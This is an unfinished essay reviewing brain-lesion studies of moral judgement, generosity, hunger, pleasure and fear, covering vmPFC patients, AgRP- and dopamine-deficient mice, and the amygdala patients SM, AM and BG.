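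Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no when asked whether they would take a particular action to achieve a particular goal. Eighteen of the scenarios raised no moral issue. Another 11 were "impersonal" moral scenarios, such as one about diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" moral scenarios, in which the harm was more direct and the proposed act more upsetting, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

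The patients answered normally on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. In eight of the personal scenarios, such as one about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, nearly everyone in the comparison groups rejected the harmful act. All six patients also rejected it in every one of the eight.

The groups differed on the other 13 personal scenarios, where ordinary people disagree. One was whether to smother one's own baby to save other people. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If healthy people said yes 20% of the time, for example, the patients would say yes about 54% of the time. Six patients are too few for a precise estimate, but in each of the 13 scenarios, a larger share of them said yes.

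*Harming Kin to Save Strangers* (Thomas, Croft and Tranel, 2011) extended this work with dilemmas that included indirectly harming a relative to save a group of strangers. Patients with vmPFC damage accepted such sacrifices more often than either comparison group, whether the harm was direct or indirect. So the patients' unusual answers don't depend on imagining a physical push. They seem to occur when saving more people requires something most people would find very hard to live with.

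### Clear reasoning or a weaker aversion to harm

Utilitarians think the right act is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone equally. In these dilemmas, they would usually sacrifice one person to save several. If the patients agree because they reason more clearly without emotion interfering, they have arguably lost a bias rather than a value. But they may give the same answer because killing someone bothers them less.

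*Cold or calculating?* describes the same dispute about healthy people. Critics see utilitarians as cold, while utilitarians say they are examining their gut reactions. Early brain scans supported the utilitarians' view, because utilitarian answers to difficult dilemmas were associated with more activity in areas involved in deliberation. *Cold or calculating?* instead links counterintuitive utilitarian answers to lower activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a part of the vmPFC, and interprets this as a weaker aversion to harming people.

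The evidence from patients also points to a weaker aversion to causing harm. Healthy people tend to be less willing to endorse the harm in a dilemma when they sweat more in response to it, but *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that patients with vmPFC damage don't show this response before they endorse the harm. These patients also decide faster than other people, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, whereas careful reasoning would probably slow them down.

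Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and sweated more during the task. Pain asymbolia shows that sweating is an imperfect guide to what people care about, but here it changes along with their answers, and hippocampal damage shifts both in the opposite direction from ventromedial damage.

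When patients with vmPFC damage judge other people's acts, they pay more attention to the outcome than to the intention, so they are unusually lenient about failed attempts to hurt someone. This finding does sound utilitarian, but it could also mean that the patients have trouble taking into account what another person was thinking.

A real utilitarian would care about strangers at least as much as other people do, so a more direct test is how the patients treat people when money is at stake. In the dictator game, a player divides some money with a stranger who has no say, and patients with vmPFC damage give away less than healthy people. In the trust game, an investor sends money to another player, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* compared ten patients with vmPFC damage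 to ten people with other brain damage and ten healthy people. The vmPFC patients returned less than the healthy players did.

*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that was closer to everyday life. Participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with a partner. Most people gave more to a partner they thought was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

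Other games have given mixed results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, in which case neither gets anything. Koenigs had earlier found that patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers unusually often. Koenigs and colleagues attributed this to poorly controlled anger when someone provokes the patients directly. But in a later experiment, patients rejected unfair offers at a normal rate when the cash was available immediately, and in another study they accepted more of them than healthy people did. Patients also cooperated more than usual in a game where each player chose how much to put into a shared pot.

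*The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the moral dilemmas had no consequences for anyone, unlike the money games, so the two may not measure the same thing. Still, a weaker aversion to harm explains the patients' speed, weak bodily responses and lower generosity better than clear-headed concern for everyone's welfare does. It also explains why the patients would not abandon a baby for convenience, because a person can reject that on principle without feeling horrified.

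### Squeezing a handgrip for a stranger

A low offer in the dictator game could mean that the giver cares less about the stranger or more about the money. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, separated these explanations by having people exert effort instead of giving up money. They tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. The groups did not differ in apathy, so a general lack of drive is unlikely to explain the results.

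In each round, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handgrip and earn between two and ten. The squeeze had to reach between 30% and 70% of the person's maximum strength for at least a second. The credits went to the participant in 75 rounds and to a stranger in another 75. Participants had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from the other side of a door. The stranger was really a member of the research team, but no participant reported any doubts.

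Patients with vmPFC damage earned 27% less for the stranger than healthy people did, and 24% less than patients with other damage. They earned about the same for themselves as both comparison groups did. Resting also earned a credit, so even a participant who never squeezed would have earned something for the stranger. The 27% figure therefore slightly understates how much less the patients did to help.

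Lockwood and colleagues used a simple equation to describe how effort reduces the value of a reward:

V = R − K × E²

R is the number of credits, E is the effort required, and K is how much effort lowers the value of the reward for that person. Suppose an offer is for 8 credits and the effort is 4. If K is 0.25, the offer is worth 8 − 4 = 4, which is more than the single credit for resting. If K is 0.5, the offer is worth 8 − 8 = 0, so resting is better.

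Each participant had one K for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. All groups, including healthy people, tended to have a higher K for the stranger. But the K for the stranger was about 2.2 times as high in patients with vmPFC damage as in patients with other damage, while the two groups had almost identical Ks for their own rewards.

Even when the patients chose to work for the stranger, they sometimes didn't squeeze hard enough. They succeeded in 87% of those attempts, compared with 95% when working for themselves. Healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time in both cases. The patients evidently had the strength, so some of their decisions to help seem to have been half-hearted.

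The patients were still willing to help, and they worked more when the reward was larger. In the equation, their concern for the stranger weighed less against effort, but it was not zero.

### Damage that makes people more helpful

The effect depended on the exact location of the damage. Lockwood and colleagues compared patients with and without damage at each point in the brain where at least five patients had lesions. Patients with damage near the midline, including the subgenual cingulate cortex, were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Patients with damage slightly further to the side, probably in area 13, showed the opposite pattern.

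In the second result, patients with damage in area 13 were more helpful than other patients in the vmPFC group, not more helpful than healthy people. Patients with damage to the side may also have had less damage near the midline, which could account for some of the difference. Lockwood and colleagues don't claim a sharp boundary between the two regions.

Even so, the total size of the lesion did not predict how helpful a patient was, which counts against the idea that people steadily lose their kindness as vmPFC damage spreads. Averaging across all the patients could also hide effects in opposite directions, which may be one reason small studies of vmPFC damage disagree.

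*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports that damage in this region can make some decisions less biased, another change that looks like an improvement. It describes a man, MJ, with damage on both sides, and 16 patients with damage on one side. MJ had also developed personality disturbances after his brain haemorrhage, so doing better on a laboratory task evidently doesn't mean that life is going well.

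### Learning what helps someone else

In Lockwood and colleagues' experiment, the screen showed how much each squeeze would earn for the stranger, but people usually have to learn what helps someone. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of learning in 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people.

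Participants repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar symbols. One won points 75% of the time and the other 25%, and they had to work out which was which. The points became money for the participant in 48 rounds, became money for a stranger in another 48, and were worth nothing in the remaining 48.

Patients with vmPFC damage picked the better symbol 57% of the time when they played for the stranger, which was not reliably better than guessing. They did better when nobody benefited, so they could learn this kind of task. Healthy people were equally accurate in both cases.

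Gueguen and colleagues modeled the learning with a standard rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for no points. The learning rate, α, determines how far a person shifts their estimate after each result. If someone's estimate for the better symbol is 0.6, a win raises it to 0.72 with an α of 0.3, but only to 0.64 with an α of 0.1.

People can have different learning rates (α) for good and bad surprises. The patients' α for good surprises was lower when they played for the stranger than when they played for nobody. Their α for bad surprises was higher when they played for the stranger than when they played for themselves. This combination makes it hard to stick with a good option. If α were 0.1 after wins and 0.3 after misses, a person's estimate of how often the better symbol wins would hover around 50%, although it wins 75% of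 the time.

Damage to the subgenual cingulate cortex was associated with both kinds of abnormal learning for the stranger, while damage to the anterior cingulate gyrus, a strip of cortex a little higher up, was associated only with overreacting to bad surprises. The subgenual area had also appeared in Lockwood and colleagues' results, and in an earlier scanning study it responded to surprises about other people's rewards but not about one's own.

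This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies recruited from the same database of 453 people and may share many patients. Most of the patients had also had the same kind of bleeding, which tends to damage neighboring brain areas together, so it is hard to be sure which area was responsible.

The patients' learning for themselves was also somewhat abnormal. Healthy people and patients with other damage were more accurate when they could win money than when the points were worthless, but patients with vmPFC damage were equally accurate either way. Gueguen and colleagues suggest that real rewards may have become less motivating for these patients. That could partly explain the results, but not why the patients did worse for a stranger than for nobody.

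### A few pounds and a bankruptcy

These experiments suggest that patients with vmPFC damage care less about strangers but still care somewhat. Results from Scheffer and colleagues suggest an even smaller loss. They showed 13 patients pictures of child refugees and asked them to choose 40 times whether to think about the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people, although the researchers had expected the patients to avoid feelings. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it found no sign that the patients were avoiding empathy.

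The reports from daily life are much worse. The families of Koenigs and colleagues' patients described them as having hardly any empathy or guilt, and EVR's life fell apart. Participants in the grip experiment could earn no more than £5 for the stranger, so the patients' failure to help cost that person a pound or two at most. This doesn't show that the effect of vmPFC damage is trivial, or that the patients in the experiment neglect their families as badly as the famous cases did.

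The size of the damage is one likely reason for the difference. Lesions averaged 3 cubic centimeters (less than a teaspoon) in Lockwood and colleagues' patients and about 33 (roughly two tablespoons) in the trust game study. Many patients in other studies have damage on only one side, and Messimeris and colleagues suggest that the intact side may compensate. The cases that become famous also tend to be the most dramatic.

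Laboratory tasks also demand less than daily life. A patient in the grip experiment did not have to notice that somebody needed help, think of something to do, or remember to do it the following week. Scheffer and colleagues repeat an old observation that patients with vmPFC damage "talk a good game" in structured tests and then fail to act appropriately outside them. Gueguen and colleagues' results fit this, since patients who had to learn how to help the stranger could barely do so. Small lapses may also add up at home. A husband who makes three-quarters of the usual effort could do little harm on any one day but wear out his wife's patience over several years.

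Patients may not report the problem themselves. Gueguen and colleagues' patients rated their own empathy about as highly as healthy people did, although they were bad at learning to help. They might not have noticed that they had changed, or the questionnaire might have measured what they believe about kindness rather than how they behave. Asking relatives to rate the same patients who do the laboratory tasks would help show how much of the trouble at home comes from caring less.

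EVR's bankruptcy is weak evidence of a loss of concern specifically for other people, because he ruined himself, whereas Lockwood and colleagues' patients worked normally for their own rewards. His divorces could have come from indifference to his wives, but also from his lost jobs, his lost savings and indecision so severe that he took hours to choose a restaurant.

Yudkowsky counts sympathy among the most critical human values, but none of these patients had clearly lost sympathy and nothing else. The patients in the grip experiment had less concern for a stranger, and the worst-affected patients had other problems too. They also knew that hurting people was wrong, and they all refused to do it in the easy dilemmas.

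## Checking for backup systems in hunger, pleasure and fear

Patients with vmPFC damage kept some concern for other people, possibly because another part of the brain supplied it. Researchers can't ethically test this by removing that part too. In animals, they can destroy one suspected source of a behavior and, if the behavior survives, destroy a second to see whether it then stops. They also have to destroy only the second source in other animals. If that alone stops the behavior, the second source was necessary all along, and the first was never an adequate backup for it.

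### Hunger in adult and newborn mice

AgRP neurons become active when a mouse has gone without food. They sit in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates basic needs, and release the signaling molecules agouti-related protein (AgRP) and neuropeptide Y (NPY), along with GABA, a chemical that quiets other neurons. Injecting AgRP or NPY into a rodent's brain makes the animal eat heavily. But *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that mice born without the genes for both molecules have no obvious trouble eating. Either hunger doesn't depend on these two signals, or the mice compensate as they grow.

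In *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005) bred mice whose AgRP neurons carried the human receptor for diphtheria toxin. They then injected the toxin at a time of their choosing to kill those neurons and spare the rest of the brain.

Within a week of a single injection, adult mice were eating less than a fifth of the normal amount. All of them lost about 20% of their body weight, and the researchers had to put them down. The mice drank more water than before, so they could still reach and lick a tube. Feeding them by hand could keep them alive.

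In newborn pups, the toxin killed about 85% of the same neurons, but losing them had very little effect. At nine weeks old, these mice ate as much as normal mice, even after a 12-hour fast. They weighed only about 11% less.

The pups might have survived on the few AgRP neurons they had left, or on new ones that grew later. Luquet and colleagues tested this by giving them the toxin again as adults, which should have starved any mouse that still relied on AgRP neurons. Five of the seven mice given the toxin in the brain survived, as did five of the eight given it in a muscle. Most had evidently come to rely on something else. The five that died had probably been relying on their remaining AgRP neurons.

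Nobody knows what took over from the missing AgRP neurons. Luquet and colleagues point out that these neurons hold back a pathway that suppresses appetite, and that this pathway may not matter much for feeding in newborns. If the neurons die before the pathway matures, the rest of the circuit can develop without them. They become essential sometime between 8 and 45 days after birth.

The newborns' recovery shows that a young brain can build an alternative system for hunger, which an older brain can't do in time. It doesn't show that adult mice already have a spare system, because adults with one would have kept eating.

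The backup for the hunger neurons that make agouti-related protein is good but incomplete. Mice that lost these neurons as newborns can go through pregnancy and feed a litter, a demanding test of appetite (*Role of Agouti-Related Protein-Expressing Neurons in Lactation*). But they don't eat more after an injection of ghrelin, a hormone that normally stimulates hunger (*Role of Hypothalamic Melanocortin System in Adaptation of Food Intake*).

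The speed of the loss may matter as well as the animal's age. Several laboratories destroyed AgRP neurons in 2005, and *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* reports that they agreed that suddenly losing these neurons is dangerous for adults. But in two of the laboratories, the mice were only smaller and ate less. Luquet and colleagues suspect that those mice had lost only some of the neurons, or had lost them gradually.

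Even in the adults that starved, the machinery for eating was still there, but another part of the brain was suppressing it, so their starvation was not quite a loss of hunger. Wu, Boyle and Palmiter (2009), in *Loss of GABAergic signaling by AgRP neurons to the parabrachial nucleus*, gave adult mice a drug that partly mimics GABA, and the mice kept eating while their AgRP neurons died. These neurons normally inhibit the parabrachial nucleus, an area of the brainstem that seems to shut down feeding when it is not inhibited.

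The molecules that AgRP neurons release are easier to replace than the neurons. *Modulation of neuropeptide Y expression in adult mice does not affect feeding* (Marie, Luquet and colleagues, 2005) found that adult mice ate as usual after a change in their NPY. Yet *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that only NPY can keep a mouse hungry for a while after a brief burst of activity in these neurons. Deleting AgRP or GABA did not abolish this effect. The signals share some functions but not others, so this is degeneracy rather than redundancy.

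### Mice that cannot make dopamine

The brain doesn't always compensate for an early loss. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes an experiment in which Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter deleted a gene that mice need to make L-DOPA, the substance from which the brain makes dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but they gradually ate and moved less, and they died at about three weeks. Injections of L-DOPA saved them, even though the injections restored dopamine in the striatum to only 10% of the normal level.

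These mice lacked dopamine from the start, so they had at least as much time to develop a substitute as the pups that lost their AgRP neurons, but they didn't develop one. A normal mouse apparently has far more dopamine than it needs for eating, but nothing that can replace it.

The mice resemble patients with auto-activation deficit. The mice are physically able to eat but don't start, and restoring dopamine production in the striatum makes them eat again (*Weight Gain, Schizophrenia and Antipsychotics*). L-DOPA also helped KD, who lost his initiative after strokes in the globus pallidus.

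However, *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that three days after their last dose of L-DOPA, the mice started meals about as often as normal mice and spent about as long on them, but ate much less. They also had difficulty with hard pellets. This complicates the comparison, because some of the starvation may come from trouble with the movements of eating rather than a lack of drive to eat.

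### Wanting food and liking it

Mice without dopamine still strongly prefer sugar water to plain water, according to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*. This fits the distinction between "wanting" and "liking" that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has long defended. Wanting is the motivation to pursue a reward, and liking is the pleasure of getting it.

A rat may ignore its food because it dislikes the taste or because it never gets as far as tasting it, and researchers can't tell which by measuring how much it eats. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalls that he and Ralph Norgren developed their taste reactivity test, published in 1978, to deal with this problem. They put a solution directly into a rat's mouth and watched its reaction. Rats stick out their tongues in response to something sweet and flail their forelimbs in response to something bitter.

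Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used the test on rats while electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, which can make a rat eat. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the rats ate over four times as much but showed no more liking for sugar and, if anything, slightly more disgust. Removing dopamine from the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, does not blunt the pleasure reaction to food. So researchers can increase or disrupt wanting without a matching change in liking.

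Liking reactions can survive a much larger loss. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren studied rats whose brainstems they had cut off from the forebrain. The rats did nothing on their own except groom, yet they reacted to tastes much as intact rats do. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren report that, when hungry, these rats accepted a taste they had rejected when full, but they didn't learn to avoid a taste that had come before an illness.

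The brainstem alone can therefore produce these reactions and adjust them to hunger, but it can't find food or learn from poisoning. The reactions don't show that the rats felt pleasure, since a tongue movement made without a forebrain may be only a reflex.

Grill and Norgren also tested "thalamic" rats, which had lost most of the forebrain but still had the thalamus connected to the brainstem. These rats reacted to every taste as if it were bitter. They had more working brain than the other group but had lost the pleasure reaction, just as the patients with pain asymbolia had smaller lesions than Roger but seemed to have lost more. Perhaps something in or near the thalamus pushes the brainstem towards rejection, and the forebrain normally suppresses this. Disconnecting both would then leave the brainstem able to produce either reaction.

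### Where damage turns liking into disgust

The ventral pallidum, a small structure beneath the globus pallidus, is one part of the forebrain that might do this. Philip Teitelbaum and Alan Epstein found that rats with lesions in the lateral hypothalamus reacted to milk as though it tasted bad. Later researchers mapped the lesions more carefully and traced the reaction to damage in the neighboring ventral pallidum. The lateral hypothalamus had looked responsible because the original lesions damaged both areas.

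Destroying or switching off the back of the ventral pallidum eliminates a rat's liking reactions and increases its disgust (*Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*). *Brain fingerprints of olfaction* describes this area as the only one where local damage is known to eliminate the capacity for a positive reaction. It is therefore a good candidate for a single point of failure in rats.

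A site in the olfactory tubercle, an area near the ventral pallidum that receives information about smells, can also increase liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports that injecting orexin, one of the brain's own signaling molecules, into this site almost doubled rats' liking reactions to sugar and halved their disgust reactions.

The olfactory tubercle can amplify pleasure but might be unable to produce it alone, so it may not be a true backup. Rats with damage confined to the ventral pallidum still have an olfactory tubercle, yet they react to sugar with disgust. A better test would be to inject orexin into the olfactory tubercle of these rats. If they began to like sugar again, that would show that the olfactory tubercle can produce pleasure without the ventral pallidum, but normally needs extra stimulation to do so.

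Human evidence is limited. When cheese disgusts people, their ventral pallidum becomes less active, which is roughly what the rat experiments predict. But according to *The Neural Bases of Disgust for Cheese*, human scans are too coarse to separate the back of this small structure from the front.

Patients with damage to the globus pallidus don't react like the rats. KD's strokes especially affected the parts connected to the vmPFC and the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex. Adam and colleagues describe apathy and insensitivity to reward rather than disgust. Habib's retired police officer, who had strokes elsewhere in the basal ganglia, reacted in nearly the opposite way to the rats and seemed satisfied even with dishes he used to dislike.

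A 51-year-old man lost both interest and pleasure after damage to the basal ganglia on both sides, probably from carbon monoxide. *Integrating DSM/ICD, Research Domain Criteria, and Descriptive Psychopathology* reports that he improved on methylphenidate, a stimulant that increases dopamine signaling. If dopamine supports wanting rather than liking, his capacity for pleasure may have been less damaged than it appeared.

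Most people with strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides don't develop such symptoms. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* (2026) reports that 12–18% have abnormal mental or behavioral signs. But these patients are not a fair test of the rat result, because their strokes may have missed the ventral pallidum. We don't know whether people depend on the ventral pallidum for pleasure, as rats seem to.

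### The woman who was not afraid of snakes

A woman known as SM lost her amygdala on both sides to Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes, but at an exotic pet store she held one for over three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. Her fear never rose above 2 out of 10. At a Halloween haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark, laughed at the monsters and scared one by poking it in the head. She found horror films entertaining, although she knew most people would find them frightening.

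SM still reported every basic emotion except fear when a handheld computer prompted her at random times over three months to record how she felt. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that her loss is specific to fear, but it may be a little wider, since she also gave "guilty" and "ashamed" the lowest possible rating throughout.

SM had been held up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and had nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She lived in a poor and dangerous area, which must explain some of these events, but Feinstein and colleagues also attribute them to her difficulty in noticing threats and learning to avoid them. She still thought snakes were hateful, but this opinion did almost nothing to keep her away from them.

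In 2013 Feinstein, John Wemmie and their colleagues finally frightened SM. They asked her and two other women with the same disease, the twins AM and BG, to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly creates a feeling of suffocation. The team expected the women to feel no fear, because Wemmie had found that in mice the amygdala detects carbon dioxide.

All three women panicked. SM waved at her mask and cried "help me!", according to WYSO's *What Makes You Feel Fear?* (2013). Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reports that this was the first fear she had felt since childhood, and that all three said they had been afraid of suffocating and dying.

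Only three of 12 healthy people panicked, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). A healthy amygdala might therefore help to restrain panic, much as the areas Roger lost may help to restrain pain. But the sample is small. If amygdala damage made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked. The twins also share their genes, so they aren't independent cases.

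The women were calm until they inhaled the gas, whereas many of the healthy people had begun to sweat beforehand and their hearts had sped up. Without an amygdala, the women could apparently still panic when they were suffocating, but they did not dread it in advance.

The surviving route is only a partial backup for fear, because it responds to a different kind of danger. At least in SM, signals from inside the body can activate it, but the sight of a knife can't. Feinstein and colleagues had suggested in 2011 that the brainstem might trigger fear in response to such internal signals. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux told Nature that plenty of evidence linked the amygdala to threat responses, but very little showed that it generates the conscious experience of fear. On that view, SM could always feel fear, but outside threats no longer set it off.

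### Twins with the same damage

Becker, Mihov and colleagues (2012), in *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala*, examined AM and BG, identical twins with amygdala damage, at age 36. Comparing them is about as close to a controlled experiment as human lesion studies get, because they had the same mutation and their damaged areas were nearly the same size (1.12 and 1.15 cubic centimeters). But AM recognized fearful faces normally, while BG misjudged 92% of them, compared with 16% for healthy women.

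Other researchers tested the twins on related abilities. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan had them identify emotions in voices (*Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, 2013) and find an angry or happy face in a crowd (*Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, 2015). Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues injected them with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound and the breath feel short (*Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, 2016).

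| Test | AM | BG |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing fear in faces | Normal | Very poor |
| Recognizing fear in voices | Normal | Normal |
| Finding angry faces faster than happy ones | Advantage lost | Advantage lost |
| One breath of 35% carbon dioxide | Panicked | Panicked |
| Highest dose of isoproterenol | Anxious, no breathlessness | Panicked, extreme breathlessness |
| People in her social network | 17 | 9 |

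Before the isoproterenol test, AM seemed to be the twin whose brain had compensated better. It was ordinary that she didn't panic during the test, since 11 of 15 healthy women didn't either. But every one of those women felt short of breath, and AM didn't. Each twin has kept something the other has lost, which suggests that a brain may replace some of a structure's functions but not others. It would therefore be misleading to say that one twin has a backup for the amygdala and the other doesn't.

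It is not certain how AM recognizes fearful faces. When she looked at them in a scanner, part of her left premotor cortex and the inferior parietal lobule on both sides were unusually active. Becker and colleagues suggest that these areas, which help people imitate what they see, took over part of the amygdala's role. The twins' disease damages the amygdala slowly from childhood, so AM's brain would have had time to adapt.

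The scans can't confirm this, because they show only that the areas were active. Researchers could test it by briefly disrupting the areas with magnetic stimulation, a harmless version of the second dose of toxin that Luquet and colleagues gave their mice. If AM then misread fearful faces, that would show that AM relies on these areas to recognize fear. Other possible explanations are that AM kept a little working amygdala tissue, or that the damage began at a different age in each twin.

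### From hunger to friendship and curiosity

The mouse experiments suggest that evolution did not provide a backup for everything an animal needs to survive. An adult mouse has no ready replacement for its AgRP neurons or its dopamine, and it starves without either. The functions that survived large losses were often narrower, such as panic at suffocation or the brainstem's reactions to taste. A value's importance is therefore a poor predictor of whether the brain could maintain it after an injury.

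It is harder to say anything similar about friendship. A researcher can weigh what a mouse eats, but friendship requires noticing how people feel, remembering them, enjoying their company and making the effort to call. No experiment on a single type of cell could remove all of these, although losing any one of them might be enough to end a friendship.

The twins provide the most direct evidence. The healthy women's social networks ranged from 9 to 37 people. AM's was about average, while BG's, with 9 people, matched the smallest. BG may have fewer friends because she misreads faces. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that AM may instead have had a busier social life early on, which gave her brain the practice it needed to adapt. The number of contacts also doesn't measure how much BG cares about her friends.

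Bickart (2014) describes three partly separate brain networks that support social life, all anchored in the amygdala. If all three depend on it, a single amygdala injury could disable them all. AM's case suggests that they don't depend on it completely, at least when the damage develops slowly.

Her social behavior is not entirely normal, however. Both twins judged fairness as other people do but punished unfair treatment differently (*Amygdala lesion profoundly alters altruistic punishment*). *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, the part most affected in the twins, are less generous than others, and that their generosity drops more steeply the less close they are to the recipient. A person with such damage might therefore still be good to a few friends but do little for acquaintances.

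None of these experiments removed an animal's or a person's interest in new things, so they don't show whether that interest has a backup. SM's case suggests that it can survive the loss of fear. At the pet store, she asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She said she was overcome with "curiosity". Her curiosity may have been no stronger than other people's, but she had no fear to restrain it, so losing one value changed what another led her to do.

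## Damage before and after values are learned

SM had felt fear as a child, so she had some chance to learn from it before she lost it. Someone with brain damage from infancy may get no such chance. Children probably learn to care about other people partly from feedback, such as being scolded or seeing a friend cry. This feedback helps to build the value but is separate from it. A person who goes deaf at 40 can still speak, but a child born deaf has great trouble learning to. If values work the same way, brain damage that stops the feedback from registering should do much more harm to a baby than to an adult.

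### Two babies with prefrontal damage

In 1999 neurologists in Iowa, including Antonio Damasio, described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. One was a 20-year-old woman who seemed to recover within days after a vehicle ran over her at 15 months. When she was three, her parents noticed that verbal or physical punishment had little effect on her. By 14 she was so disruptive that she had to live in a treatment facility. She stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly, abused people verbally and physically, and had no friends. She became pregnant at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

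The other patient was a 23-year-old man. Surgeons had removed a tumor from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. His problems were mild in his first years at school and got much worse after he graduated. Left to himself, he watched television and listened to music. He ran up large debts, committed badly planned thefts and sometimes attacked people. He too had a child and did nothing to look after it. Neither patient showed any guilt, and both still depended on their parents.

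The parents were college-educated and had devoted a lot of time and money to these children, whose siblings behaved normally. Both patients had normal intelligence. In the Iowa gambling task, they did as badly as adults with vmPFC damage and, like them, didn't sweat before choosing a bad deck. They did sweat at a sudden loud noise, so their bodies could still produce the response.

Their moral reasoning was less like that of patients whose damage occurred in adulthood. In one test, an examiner describes a man who can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug, then asks what he should do and why. The score depends on the reasons rather than the choice. Both patients reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They also came up with few solutions to everyday conflicts, such as two people wanting to watch different television channels. People whose damage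 dates from adulthood can usually give mature answers to such questions, even if they don't act on them. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 such patients and found that they rarely stole or became violent and, like EVR, mainly harmed themselves.

The team suggested that the damage had disrupted the brain's handling of reward and punishment, so the two patients never acquired the knowledge that adults fall back on. For comparison, the team noted that children who lose the whole left cerebral cortex at about the same age grow up with language problems that seem smaller than these patients' social problems. The team acknowledged that language problems and social problems are hard to measure on one scale. But if the comparison is fair, a young brain compensates more easily for the loss of its main language areas than for the loss of whatever the prefrontal cortex contributes to moral learning.

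### Cheating on taxes and harming the boss

Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and their colleagues tested a larger group in 2014. Ulu (2014) reports in *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* that the study included eight people with vmPFC damage from age 16 or earlier and nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain. For comparison, the researchers reused the answers of the adult patients and healthy people in Koenigs and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas.

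This time the important scenarios were the easy ones, in which a person could gain something by breaking a moral rule, such as lying on a résumé to get a job or harming an annoying boss. People with early vmPFC damage were significantly more likely than any other group to say they would do these things. They answered normally when a lie would protect other people from physical harm, and approved of nearly all such lies. So they evidently gave some weight to other people's welfare, but tended to put their own interests first when the two conflicted.

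The age at which damage occurred made a difference even within childhood. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that people with damage from before age five accepted self-serving acts most often, followed by those with damage from their school years. People whose damage came between 30 and 60 accepted them about as often as healthy people did. This would be expected if people need the vmPFC to learn that selfish acts are wrong but can judge such simple cases without it once they have learned. But the two younger groups had only eight people in total, so one or two unusual patients could have produced much of the difference between those groups.

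A less alarming explanation for a yes is candor. Many healthy people cheat on their taxes but wouldn't admit it to a researcher. Patients whose damage came in adulthood have had decades to learn which answer people expect, whereas those with damage from infancy may not know, or may see no reason to pretend. The 1999 patients' records of theft and violence make it unlikely that patients with early damage are merely more candid. Still, answers to hypothetical questions can't show how much of the difference is in what people value and how much is in what they admit to.

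Taber-Thomas and his colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study and found that criminals with psychopathy also accept more self-serving acts than other criminals do. The two groups may still have different problems. Most people with psychopathy have brains that look normal on an ordinary scan, and the 1999 patients committed impulsive offenses and made almost childlike attempts to cover them up.

### Children who knew the rules

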